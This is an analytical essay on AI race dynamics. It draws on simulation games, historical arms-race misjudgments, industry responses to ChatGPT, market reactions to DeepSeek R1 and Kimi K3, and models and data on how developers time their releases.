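A role-playing game can include a disaster that everyone shares, which is hard to put into an experiment. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. They choose policies and research projects, some of them in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly AGI. Each team that builds it must roll dice to determine whether its system is safe, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly.

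In the games, companies almost always raced when their research was public. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves until near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy the final technology the chance to delay, but no team ever delayed because of safety concerns. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader.

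Ignorance of the danger doesn't easily explain this result. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The five conference games were held within the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common. The result appears to fit a prisoner's dilemma, or an assurance game in which the players trusted each other too little.

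But the designers built the game as a race, giving the teams victory conditions and setting it up so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted. After an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it wanted to break it, which may have prompted some players to consider doing so. Several teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, when a team that waited would have lost its chance to win. The players also had no real companies or countries at stake.

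The record of the games is also thin. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the recollections of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. The games are most useful for showing how an agreement might fail, and we cannot use them to estimate how often real agreements would fail.

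### Racing against a misjudged rival

Every model that uses a lead requires someone to know or guess its size, and governments have guessed badly. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, would build a bomb first. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the German effort stayed small. American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 that showed how little progress Germany had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project, but his colleagues carried on and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

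The Germans were wrong too. Their leading physicists believed that they were ahead, and some at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

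Both episodes began as preemption would predict, but the United States continued each effort after learning that its rival was behind, which fits the prediction less well. By 1944 it also wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Missile programs had supporters in the armed forces, in Congress and among manufacturers. A race can therefore create interests that keep it going after the original reason for it has disappeared.

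Studies of leads in AI should use what decision-makers believed at the time about who was ahead. A researcher who compared American spending with the true number of Soviet missiles would wrongly conclude that the United States had no reason to hurry. The comparison with AI is limited because bombs and missiles mainly threatened the enemy, whereas in AI race models a careless developer also endangers itself.

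## How did the industry respond to ChatGPT?

In the eight months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Anthropic released their own chatbots, and new companies entered the field. Three years later, Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* described the launch as the accidental start of an arms race. The timing fits that description, but companies had planned some of these moves before ChatGPT appeared. The table lists the main events and how far ChatGPT seems to have caused them.

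| Date | Event | Role of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google managers declare a "code red" | Caused it |
| January 2023 | Microsoft makes a new investment in OpenAI | Talks began earlier; may have affected the size or date |
| February 2023 | Google limits the publication of AI research | Caused it |
| February 6, 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard | Caused the product, but not the technology behind it |
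| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft announces a new Bing with a chatbot | Microsoft had planned a chatbot earlier; effect on the date unclear |
| February 8, 2023 | Alphabet's shares fall after Bard makes an error | Indirect cause, through Bard |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | None in its training; effect on the date unclear |
| March 14, 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude to the public | None in its creation; effect on the date unclear |
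| March 16, 2023 | Baidu unveils Ernie Bot | Probably sped it up |
| April 20, 2023 | Google merges its two AI laboratories | Probably sped it up |
| April to July 2023 | Mistral and xAI enter the field | Made money easier to raise; otherwise unclear |

### Google's "code red"

Google's managers declared a "code red," an internal emergency, within three weeks of the launch. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) reports that one executive called the response to chatbots make-or-break for the company. A New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald attributes the code red to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai later denied issuing it but, according to Search Engine Journal, confirmed that he was urging teams to move quickly.

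The New York Times report, which draws on an internal presentation, is the best evidence of what changed at Google. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time there since 2019, returned to review its AI strategy and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023.

Some of those products were not responses to ChatGPT. Less than two weeks after the launch, a council of senior executives met to review products that Google expected to show at its conference in May. They included an image generator and the third version of an app for testing prototypes, and Google can hardly have conceived all of them since the launch. Alphabet, Google's parent company, cut about 12,000 jobs that January amid concerns about the economy, so cost-cutting may explain part of the upheaval.

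### Which chatbots came from older plans?

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft announced the new Bing the next day. Neither could have built its product in response to the other's, but either might have changed the date of its announcement. Google had a reason to, because the press had reported in January that Microsoft was working on a new Bing. If Google hurried to announce first, it was preempting Microsoft, at least in publicity. The public could not use Bard until March 21.

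ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* noted that outsiders had expected Bard in May, and that it was unknown whether Google had brought the date forward. Later reporting suggests Google hurried. According to Quartz's summary of a Wired investigation, Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Bard opened to the public 111 days after ChatGPT did. It ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had already let a small number of people try.

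Microsoft was planning a chatbot before ChatGPT's release. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reports that Microsoft employees objected to the plan around May 2022, warning that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation. Microsoft had also been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that the two were in advanced talks about a further investment. ChatGPT therefore did not start the negotiations that led to the $10 billion investment Fortune (2023) reported, though it may have helped to conclude them.

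GPT-4 shows that the order of releases can be misleading. OpenAI released it five weeks after the Bard and Bing announcements but had finished training it in August 2022, more than three months before launching ChatGPT, so it was not built in response to either product. The new Bing was already running on GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed on the day of the release. OpenAI also spent months testing and adjusting the model after training, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT's success made every developer skip its tests. However, Microsoft had given some Bing users access to a version of the model well before OpenAI released it.

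Anthropic released Claude to the public on the same day that GPT-4 came out. The first version of Claude existed before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can have affected only the release date. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had been developing language models under the Ernie name since 2019. Fortune (2023) wrote that ChatGPT's success appeared to have surprised Chinese technology companies, which were rushing to catch up. ChatGPT probably led Baidu to release Ernie Bot sooner, but a journalist's impression from August 2023 is weaker evidence than a release schedule from before ChatGPT's launch would be.

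Google merged DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain. Pichai wrote that the merger would "accelerate our progress in AI," which suggests that competition at least affected the timing. But companies also merge overlapping teams to save money, and Google had just laid off staff.

New developers are the hardest to classify. Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and Elon Musk announced xAI in July. They might have started companies anyway, as Mustafa Suleyman did when he left Google and founded Inflection AI in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT did make it easier to raise money. According to Financial Advisor, investors put more than $21 billion into generative AI startups in the first nine months of 2023, up from just over $5 billion in 2022. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI might account for almost half of the 2023 figure.

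### What did Alphabet's share price measure?

In a demonstration, the chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% on February 8, when the error became widely known, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value.

An event study could not separate the effect of Google's error on its share price from the effects of two other events: Microsoft had presented the new Bing the day before the fall, and Google gave a presentation in Paris that same day. Fortune (2023) pointed out that ChatGPT and Bing had made mistakes too. Investors may have reacted more strongly to Google's error because Google had more to lose. The fall is evidence that they feared for its search business, but it is little evidence of who they thought would build AGI.

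### Why did Google stop sharing its research?

Google's limit on publishing has the clearest link to ChatGPT, because the executive who announced it gave the reason. At a meeting in February 2023, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told his researchers that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Two people with knowledge of the meeting described it to the Washington Post (*Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, 2023). The "T" in ChatGPT stands for transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

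Other developers also became more secretive. OpenAI omitted GPT-4's size, training data and training compute from its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety.

Google DeepMind later introduced stricter vetting of papers, according to a 2025 Financial Times report based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts the report, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

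Secrecy can drive a company's researchers away. Some Google researchers left because of the 2023 limits. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind lost more staff to rivals as it tightened its rules, though rivals' pay and prospects could also explain the increase.

Secrecy may also make a race harder to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a breach is more attractive when detection is slow. Google's limits on publishing may have little effect, though, because papers reveal more about methods than about how far along the next model is.

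### How far did Google relax its reviews?

Google's internal presentation is the strongest evidence. The company planned a fast-track review called the "Green Lane," which would push the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products sooner. Development teams would be able to do some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for a chatbot in search, but Google set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hateful content rather than prevent them.

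Altman responded on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase." He promised that OpenAI would keep reducing the risk it accepted as its models became more powerful.

The Bard team worked much faster than was usual at Google. Victor's *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* reports that a legal review could start and end within a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter took a week. A project with the whole company's attention may have spent less time waiting, so the speed alone doesn't prove that the reviews were worse.

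Complaints from Google employees are more worrying. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023, reprinted from Bloomberg) describes what they found when Google asked them to test Bard before release. One called it "a pathological liar," and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, almost 7,000 people saw a message in which one employee asked colleagues not to launch it. In March, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had concluded that Bard was not ready.

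Google disputed that it had been careless. In Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, Gennai says a group of senior leaders approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Fox News reported that she also argued that Bard was a preview and that demonstrations did not typically go through the usual review steps, and that an anonymous source at Google flatly rejected this. A Google spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company had completed hundreds of reviews since 2018 and still applied the process to AI products it launched. Pichai said Google had given Bard a lightweight model out of caution, though The Decoder noted that smaller models are also cheaper to run.

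Google employees disagreed about the value of the company's standards for AI products. Two teams had drawn up about 20 policy priorities for Bard, and one employee called them "reasonably clear and relatively robust." Others thought that scoring products against such standards was largely performative.

Google's ordinary rules also let executives overrule reviewers. When an issue might affect several products, a council of senior executives made the decision, according to Google's own outline of the process. Former members of its AI ethics team had doubts well before ChatGPT. In June 2022, one told Tech Brew (2022) that extra money for the team would not change who held power. Microsoft also went ahead with a chatbot despite objections its employees had raised before ChatGPT existed. The overruling of Gennai's team is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT changed anything. The presentation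 is much better evidence because it records a deliberate change of policy and doesn't depend on the memories of unhappy employees.

It is unclear whether Google lowered its safety level in the sense race models use. The main risks it listed were copyright, privacy and antitrust, and its reviewers worried about false or dangerous advice. These are real harms, but none is a disaster that would ruin every competitor. A company could tolerate more false answers from a chatbot and still be careful to avoid a catastrophe, or it might not have considered the risk of catastrophe at all.

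### A race, a threat to search, or a new market?

Google seems to have acted most like an established company defending its main business. Before ChatGPT, its executives worried that public AI products could damage its reputation and search advertising, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Suleyman told the Washington Post that Google had been protecting its revenue rather than being cautious, though he was launching a competing chatbot that week.

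A made-up example shows why such a company might wait and then suddenly hurry. Suppose search earns Google 100 a year, and any popular chatbot would reduce that by 60. If only Google could offer a chatbot, and the chatbot earned 40, launching it would leave Google with 80, so Google would do better to wait. Once a rival has launched, Google loses the 60 anyway. It then earns 40 without a chatbot, or 60 with one if its share of the new market brings in 20. Google should now launch as soon as it can, even though its opinions about AGI and the danger haven't changed.

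The timing also fits this explanation. ChatGPT was a refined version of models that OpenAI had already offered to software developers, and Google had a comparable chatbot. The launch provided new information mainly about what the public wanted. A company racing toward AGI would have had reason to respond earlier, to the models themselves.

Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had no search business, so defending search cannot explain their conduct. They and their investors may have been responding to a new market. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and Bouchard notes that OpenAI began charging $20 a month for a premium version on February 1, 2023. Everyone learned at about the same time that people would use chatbots and pay for them, so the launch was partly a common shock. Japanese manufacturers had learned a similar lesson from Suntory's honey and lemon drink in 1986.

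There is less evidence of a race for AGI itself. Google restricted its papers to hold back a rival, but ordinary companies guard trade secrets too. Its top executives had avoided the term AGI but, according to the Washington Post, began to talk about it more during these months. Google put Demis Hassabis in charge of the merged laboratory, and he said in May 2023 that human-level AI might be only a few years away, or maybe a decade. Google could have hurried at first to protect search and then found itself in a race for AGI.

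### Which predictions does the episode support?

Google sped up after a rival's advance, as preemption predicts. The evidence for this includes planning documents as well as dates. But all three explanations predict that Google would speed up, so its response doesn't favor race models over the other two.

The episode counts against the prediction that competitors who fall behind give up. Neither Google nor Baidu did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google said 900 million people regularly used Gemini, its successor to Bard.

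Google also accepted more risk while it was behind, which resembles the laggard's behavior in Roussel and colleagues' subversion. But it was clearly behind only in products, and race models define a lead by capability. In December 2022, an outsider could not have said with confidence which company had the better unreleased model.

The industry's response to ChatGPT cannot be used to test whether leaders become less careful as their leads narrow. We would need to measure the gap at several dates and know what precautions the leader was taking at each, but most of the detailed reporting on reviews concerns Google, which was trying to catch up. The response also cannot be used to test whether rivals match restraint. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for months of testing, but it had not announced the model, so rivals had no visible slowdown to match.

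## How did companies and markets respond to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3?

ChatGPT had mainly shown other companies what customers wanted. Two later models, both from China, surprised people about what AI cost and who could build it. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mathematics and science. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came third on an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Moonshot promised to publish K3's parameters too.

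*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares the two releases. The main difference was price. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of training R1's base model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research, compared with the $79 million Stanford's AI Index had estimated for GPT-4. Later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figures, but investors had already reacted.

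K3 cost $15 per million tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used a lot of tokens. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests with K3 cost 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost four times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5. K3 was the slowest of the six models Taboga compared.

### A closer rival or a cheaper technology?

R1 and K3 both brought a rival closer. R1 also made the technology cheaper, but K3 didn't make it much cheaper, so comparing how companies and markets responded to each might help separate the effect of a closer rival from the effect of lower prices.

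If developers are trying to preempt rivals, a closer rival should make them hurry and perhaps buy more chips. Cheaper technology has a less certain effect on spending. If the cost of a task falls by 90%, total spending rises only if customers ask for more than ten times as many tasks.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of racing. When costs fall, a developer can do more with the same budget, so it could spend less after R1 and still move faster than before.

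### What did investors react to?

Share prices reacted to R1 a week after its release. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), the public reaction peaked on January 27, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. Taboga therefore measures price changes from the close on Friday, January 24, to the close on Monday, January 27. The reaction to K3 was almost immediate, so he uses the closing prices of July 15 and July 17.

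| | R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX, an index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |

Taboga interprets R1 as news about the cost of AI. If developers could train and run a leading model so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. He interprets K3 as news about the number of suppliers, because shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that sold similar models, fell the most. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, had made the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index until K3 appeared. Shares in Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also build models but have other large businesses, barely fell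 or rose.

Other evidence supports his interpretation of R1. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that, across 29 model releases, the companies most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed on average around launch dates. Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium* reports that shares in Vistra, an American power company, fell more than 25% on January 27. Vistra does not compete with DeepSeek, but it would sell less electricity if AI needed fewer data centers. Companies that might use AI did better. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) finds that American companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure.

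The evidence for K3 is weaker. Zhipu and MiniMax had no share prices in January 2025, so we can't tell whether R1 would have hurt them just as much. The size of Zhipu's loss also depends on the dates chosen. TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* dates K3's release to July 17, presumably because of the time difference, and reports that Zhipu fell by 28.5% that day. For the total to reach 35.1%, Zhipu must also have lost about 9% on July 16, probably before K3 was out. It fell by another 19.6% on July 20, so ending the window one trading day later would raise the loss from 35% to 48%.

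Some investors also feared that cheaper models like K3 would leave the industry with too many data centers, according to IBTimes Australia's *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets*. Shares in the chip manufacturer TSMC fell by 7% on July 17 even though the company reported a large rise in profit. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4% the following Monday because other investors expected more competition to increase spending on infrastructure.

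Taboga warns that none of his figures are causal estimates. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. He also doesn't treat the falls as upper limits on each release's effect, because good news at the same time could have hidden a larger loss.

### Did R1 make OpenAI hurry?

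OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31, 2025, 11 days after R1. It had announced the model before R1 came out, though *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes o3-mini as a response. Quartz reported in December 2024 that Altman planned to launch it around the end of January. On January 17, he wrote that OpenAI had finalized a version and would release it in a couple of weeks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon*.

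The model came out exactly two weeks after that post. Warren called it on time in *OpenAI launches new o3-mini reasoning model with a free ChatGPT version*. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1. According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, OpenAI maintained that it had kept to its original schedule. If OpenAI did move the date, it was probably only by days.

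R1 also could not have cut short the outside safety testing of o3-mini, which OpenAI had already finished. In the full post, which Windows Central (2025) reproduced, Altman thanked the external researchers who had tested the model. A dated plan like Altman's is missing for GPT-5.2 and Google's Bard.

R1 may have sped up other releases. On January 27, Altman wrote that "we will pull up some releases," according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, but he did not say which. On February 2, OpenAI announced deep research, a tool that spends several minutes researching a question. Mercer and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether OpenAI had rushed the tool's release because of R1.

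R1 could also have influenced the terms on which OpenAI offered o3-mini. TechRadar's *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all* (2025) reproduces Altman's January 23 post announcing that free users would get the model. He posted it three days after R1's release but before share prices fell. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models in its own products, also made o1 free to users of its Copilot assistant a few days before o3-mini came out, according to a copy of Warren's article on techyes.

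OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, 63% less than for its predecessor, o1-mini, but still twice the price of R1. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had cut its price per token by 95% since launching GPT-4. At that average pace, prices would have fallen by about 45% in the four and a half months between o1-mini and o3-mini. R1 might explain some of the rest, but price cuts from one model to the next rarely match the average pace. Mercer and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI had cut prices twice within days, but they did not list the cuts.

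Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said on January 30 that the company's mission was "to make sure the U.S. wins this race." Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025), which quotes him, also mentions reports that OpenAI was seeking tens of billions of dollars from the investment company SoftBank. Weil may have meant it, but he also had reason to make OpenAI sound important to the country.

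Several Chinese developers released models around the same time as R1, and not all of them could have been reacting to it. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, on the same day as R1. iFlytek had released a reasoning model five days earlier, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released a cheap model two days later. Mercer and colleagues suggest that shortages of data and computing power had pushed Chinese developers toward similar methods, which would be a common shock. They also mention that DeepSeek may simply have rushed to finish R1 before the Chinese New Year.

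DeepSeek then created another common shock by publishing its method. By January 25, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had reproduced some of R1's reasoning behavior in a much smaller model, using only 8,000 mathematics problems. A developer that improved its models in the following months might have been applying DeepSeek's method rather than trying to beat DeepSeek.

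### Why did American companies give models away?

Taboga presents open-weight releases by American companies as partly a response to Chinese competition. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 models that December, and Google continued its Gemma series. But American companies had released open-weight models before R1, including Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and Google's first Gemma models. OpenAI's release is the most likely of these to have been influenced by R1, since the company was known for keeping its best models closed, but it came more than six months after R1.

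Ordinary competition explains these releases better than a race for AGI does. A company racing to finish first would normally keep useful technology from its rivals. Taboga compares the releases with the 1990s, when many software companies responded to free software by supporting free products and earning money from the services around them. Nvidia, for example, can give away a model and sell more chips to people who run it. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, so it could compete for developers who wanted open weights without giving up its lead.

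### The launches after K3

A few days after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of Artificial Analysis's index. Google also released new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Taboga calls these rapid competitive responses, but he doesn't give either company's earlier release plans, so it is unclear whether they changed their schedules. Some commentators think American developers keep finished models in reserve and release them when a rival catches up. Taboga says the timing fits this idea but that no public evidence confirms it.

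K3 may also have been less of a threat than its scores suggested. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. It attributed about 3.4 million queries to Moonshot. Moonshot has not said whether it used such data for K3.

Taboga explains that a copied model might do worse on long tasks than on short tests because each step is another chance to depart from the original's behavior, and the model may never have learned how to recover. If the chance of departing is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one departure over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If K3 did depend on copying, Moonshot might stay close to the leaders without being able to overtake them. The leaders could then protect themselves by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts, as some already do, instead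 of developing models faster.

Moonshot also lacked computing power. Within days of the launch, it paused new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted them.

### Why did demand for chips keep growing?

After R1, investors briefly feared that demand for chips would fall. Altman disagreed, saying that demand for AI would grow and companies would need the computing power to meet it (Mezha.Media, 2025). He was not neutral, since his company was raising money to buy computing power, but he was right about demand. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

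This growth fits preemption, since developers may have bought more chips because a rival was closer. But it could also have happened because AI became cheaper and customers used much more of it. Taboga favors this second explanation, which economists call the Jevons paradox, using estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. Weekly use there grew 14-fold in the year after R1, from 0.53 trillion tokens to 7.49 trillion, and reached 58 trillion in July 2026.

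On OpenRouter, use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew almost 40-fold over those 18 months. Their share of use fell from 64% to 62% in the first year, then to 23% in the next six months. R1 therefore did not immediately take much of their share, and even when the four companies lost share, they needed more computing power to serve their customers. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and its customers probably switch models more readily than most.

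Demand for chips also grew because reasoning models and agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use more tokens per task than ordinary chatbots. Developers would have needed more chips for them even if DeepSeek had never released R1, and many had planned large purchases before its release.

K3 should eventually provide a better test, because it was only slightly cheaper than its closest competitors. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise after K3's release. To show that K3 increased spending, researchers would need to compare American developers' purchasing plans from before July 2026 with their later orders, and to separate orders for training new models from orders for serving customers. A closer rival could affect both, but an increase in training orders beyond what growing sales could explain would be better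 evidence of a race.

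## Do developers time their releases to rivals' launches?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, but a single pair of dates could be a coincidence. A long list of releases gives researchers more evidence. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compiled one for its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, covering 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

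GovAI found that 11% of the releases it studied reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Using public sources, it tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It attributes nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that wasn't ready. The report has not been peer-reviewed.

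When European rules delayed a model's launch there, the companies launched in the United States anyway. They apparently preferred an early American launch to a simultaneous one, though a company without rivals would also want to earn money sooner. GovAI did not set out to study reactions to rivals, and its analysis does not compare launch dates with the companies' planned dates or with competitors' recent releases. The analysis also leaves out xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

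### How much shorter have the intervals become?

Any count of "major" releases depends on the definition of "major". Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, an automatically generated report, uses a public list of 223 releases by ten developers. GovAI found more releases from only four developers over nearly the same eight years. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts only flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023.

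| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable, ten developers | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to July) |
| Segreto, flagships of seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to June) |

Both counts show the interval between releases shrinking by well over half from 2023 to 2025. In 2026, the interval nearly halved again in Segreto's count but barely changed in Keenable's. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, found no upward trend in monthly releases from November 2025 on.

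The average time between releases across the industry can shorten without any company speeding up, because more companies are releasing models. Two developers that each release a model every 120 days produce one every 60 days on average, and six produce one every 20 days. A test for acceleration should therefore look at each company's own releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, the study of share prices around launches, lists two OpenAI releases in the last eight and a half months of 2024 and six in 2025, but two Google releases in each period. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, a blog post, similarly finds that OpenAI and Anthropic were accelerating while DeepSeek kept to a steady quarterly schedule. If every developer were releasing sooner to preempt rivals, these differences would need some explanation.

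### A model of when to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) gives a formal account of why developers might release early. Qi describes the preprint as preliminary and incomplete. In Qi's setup, two companies start developing a model at the same time, and each chooses when to release it. The first to release gets a fixed share of the market, and the other gets the rest.

In Qi's main example, quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*), so it rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. Profit is quality times market share, discounted at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. A monopolist releases when further development would add less to profit than discounting would take away, which happens at *t* = ln 11, or about 2.40, when quality is about 0.91.

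If a rival is added and the first to release gets 70% of the market, two developers who both planned to wait until 2.40 would each gain by releasing slightly before the other. This undercutting stops at 0.38, because releasing first any earlier would earn less than releasing second. Quality is then only 0.32.

Qi argues that both companies release at 0.38, and that the model therefore predicts clusters of releases. But the example itself contradicts this. Once one company has released, the other has nothing left to preempt, and Qi's own calculation has it wait until 2.40. The profits are:

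- First, at 0.38: 0.7 × 0.96 × 0.32 = 0.21
- Second, at 2.40: 0.3 × 0.79 × 0.91 = 0.21
- Both at 0.38, with half the market each: 0.5 × 0.96 × 0.32 = 0.15

A company that expected its rival to release at 0.38 would do better to wait. The model therefore implies one hurried release, followed by a gap more than five times as long as the first company's development time. Releases are also staggered in Qi's version, where one company is faster. On this reading, four launches in two weeks would be evidence against the model.

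In Qi's model, the second company can wait because it keeps 30% of the market however late it releases. If its share shrank with every week of delay, it might hurry too, and such a model could produce clusters of releases. Qi's model also has each company release only once, while real developers release repeatedly.

The result depends heavily on the first-mover share. If that share is 55% instead of 70%, the same formula puts the first release at about 1.05, and at 50% the incentive to preempt disappears. The evidence on the real share is mixed. According to Smith School of Business (2026), a study of mobile apps from May 2023 to December 2025 found that ChatGPT had about 79% of the market. But it also found that major releases enlarged the whole market, with little sign that one model's gains came from another's losses. Business customers seem ready to switch. Several executives told Axios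 that their companies were avoiding long commitments to any one model (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026).

Competition could even delay releases. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can make companies deploy AI too early, but a company may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. A developer might also release in bursts without any rival. *Real Option AI* (2025) explains the alternation of quiet periods, small patches and occasional larger changes by how hard each kind of release is to reverse.

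### Four models in 13 days

Qi's main evidence for clustering comes from November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. Qi writes that the four came out within six days, but those dates span 13 days.

A scan test estimates how often such a bunch would appear if releases fell at random. It needs an average release rate, ideally from a list compiled for another purpose. The share-price study's calendar has 29 releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek from April 18, 2024, to March 5, 2026. It also has three xAI releases from those months but omits Grok 4.1. Including all four makes 33 releases in 687 days.

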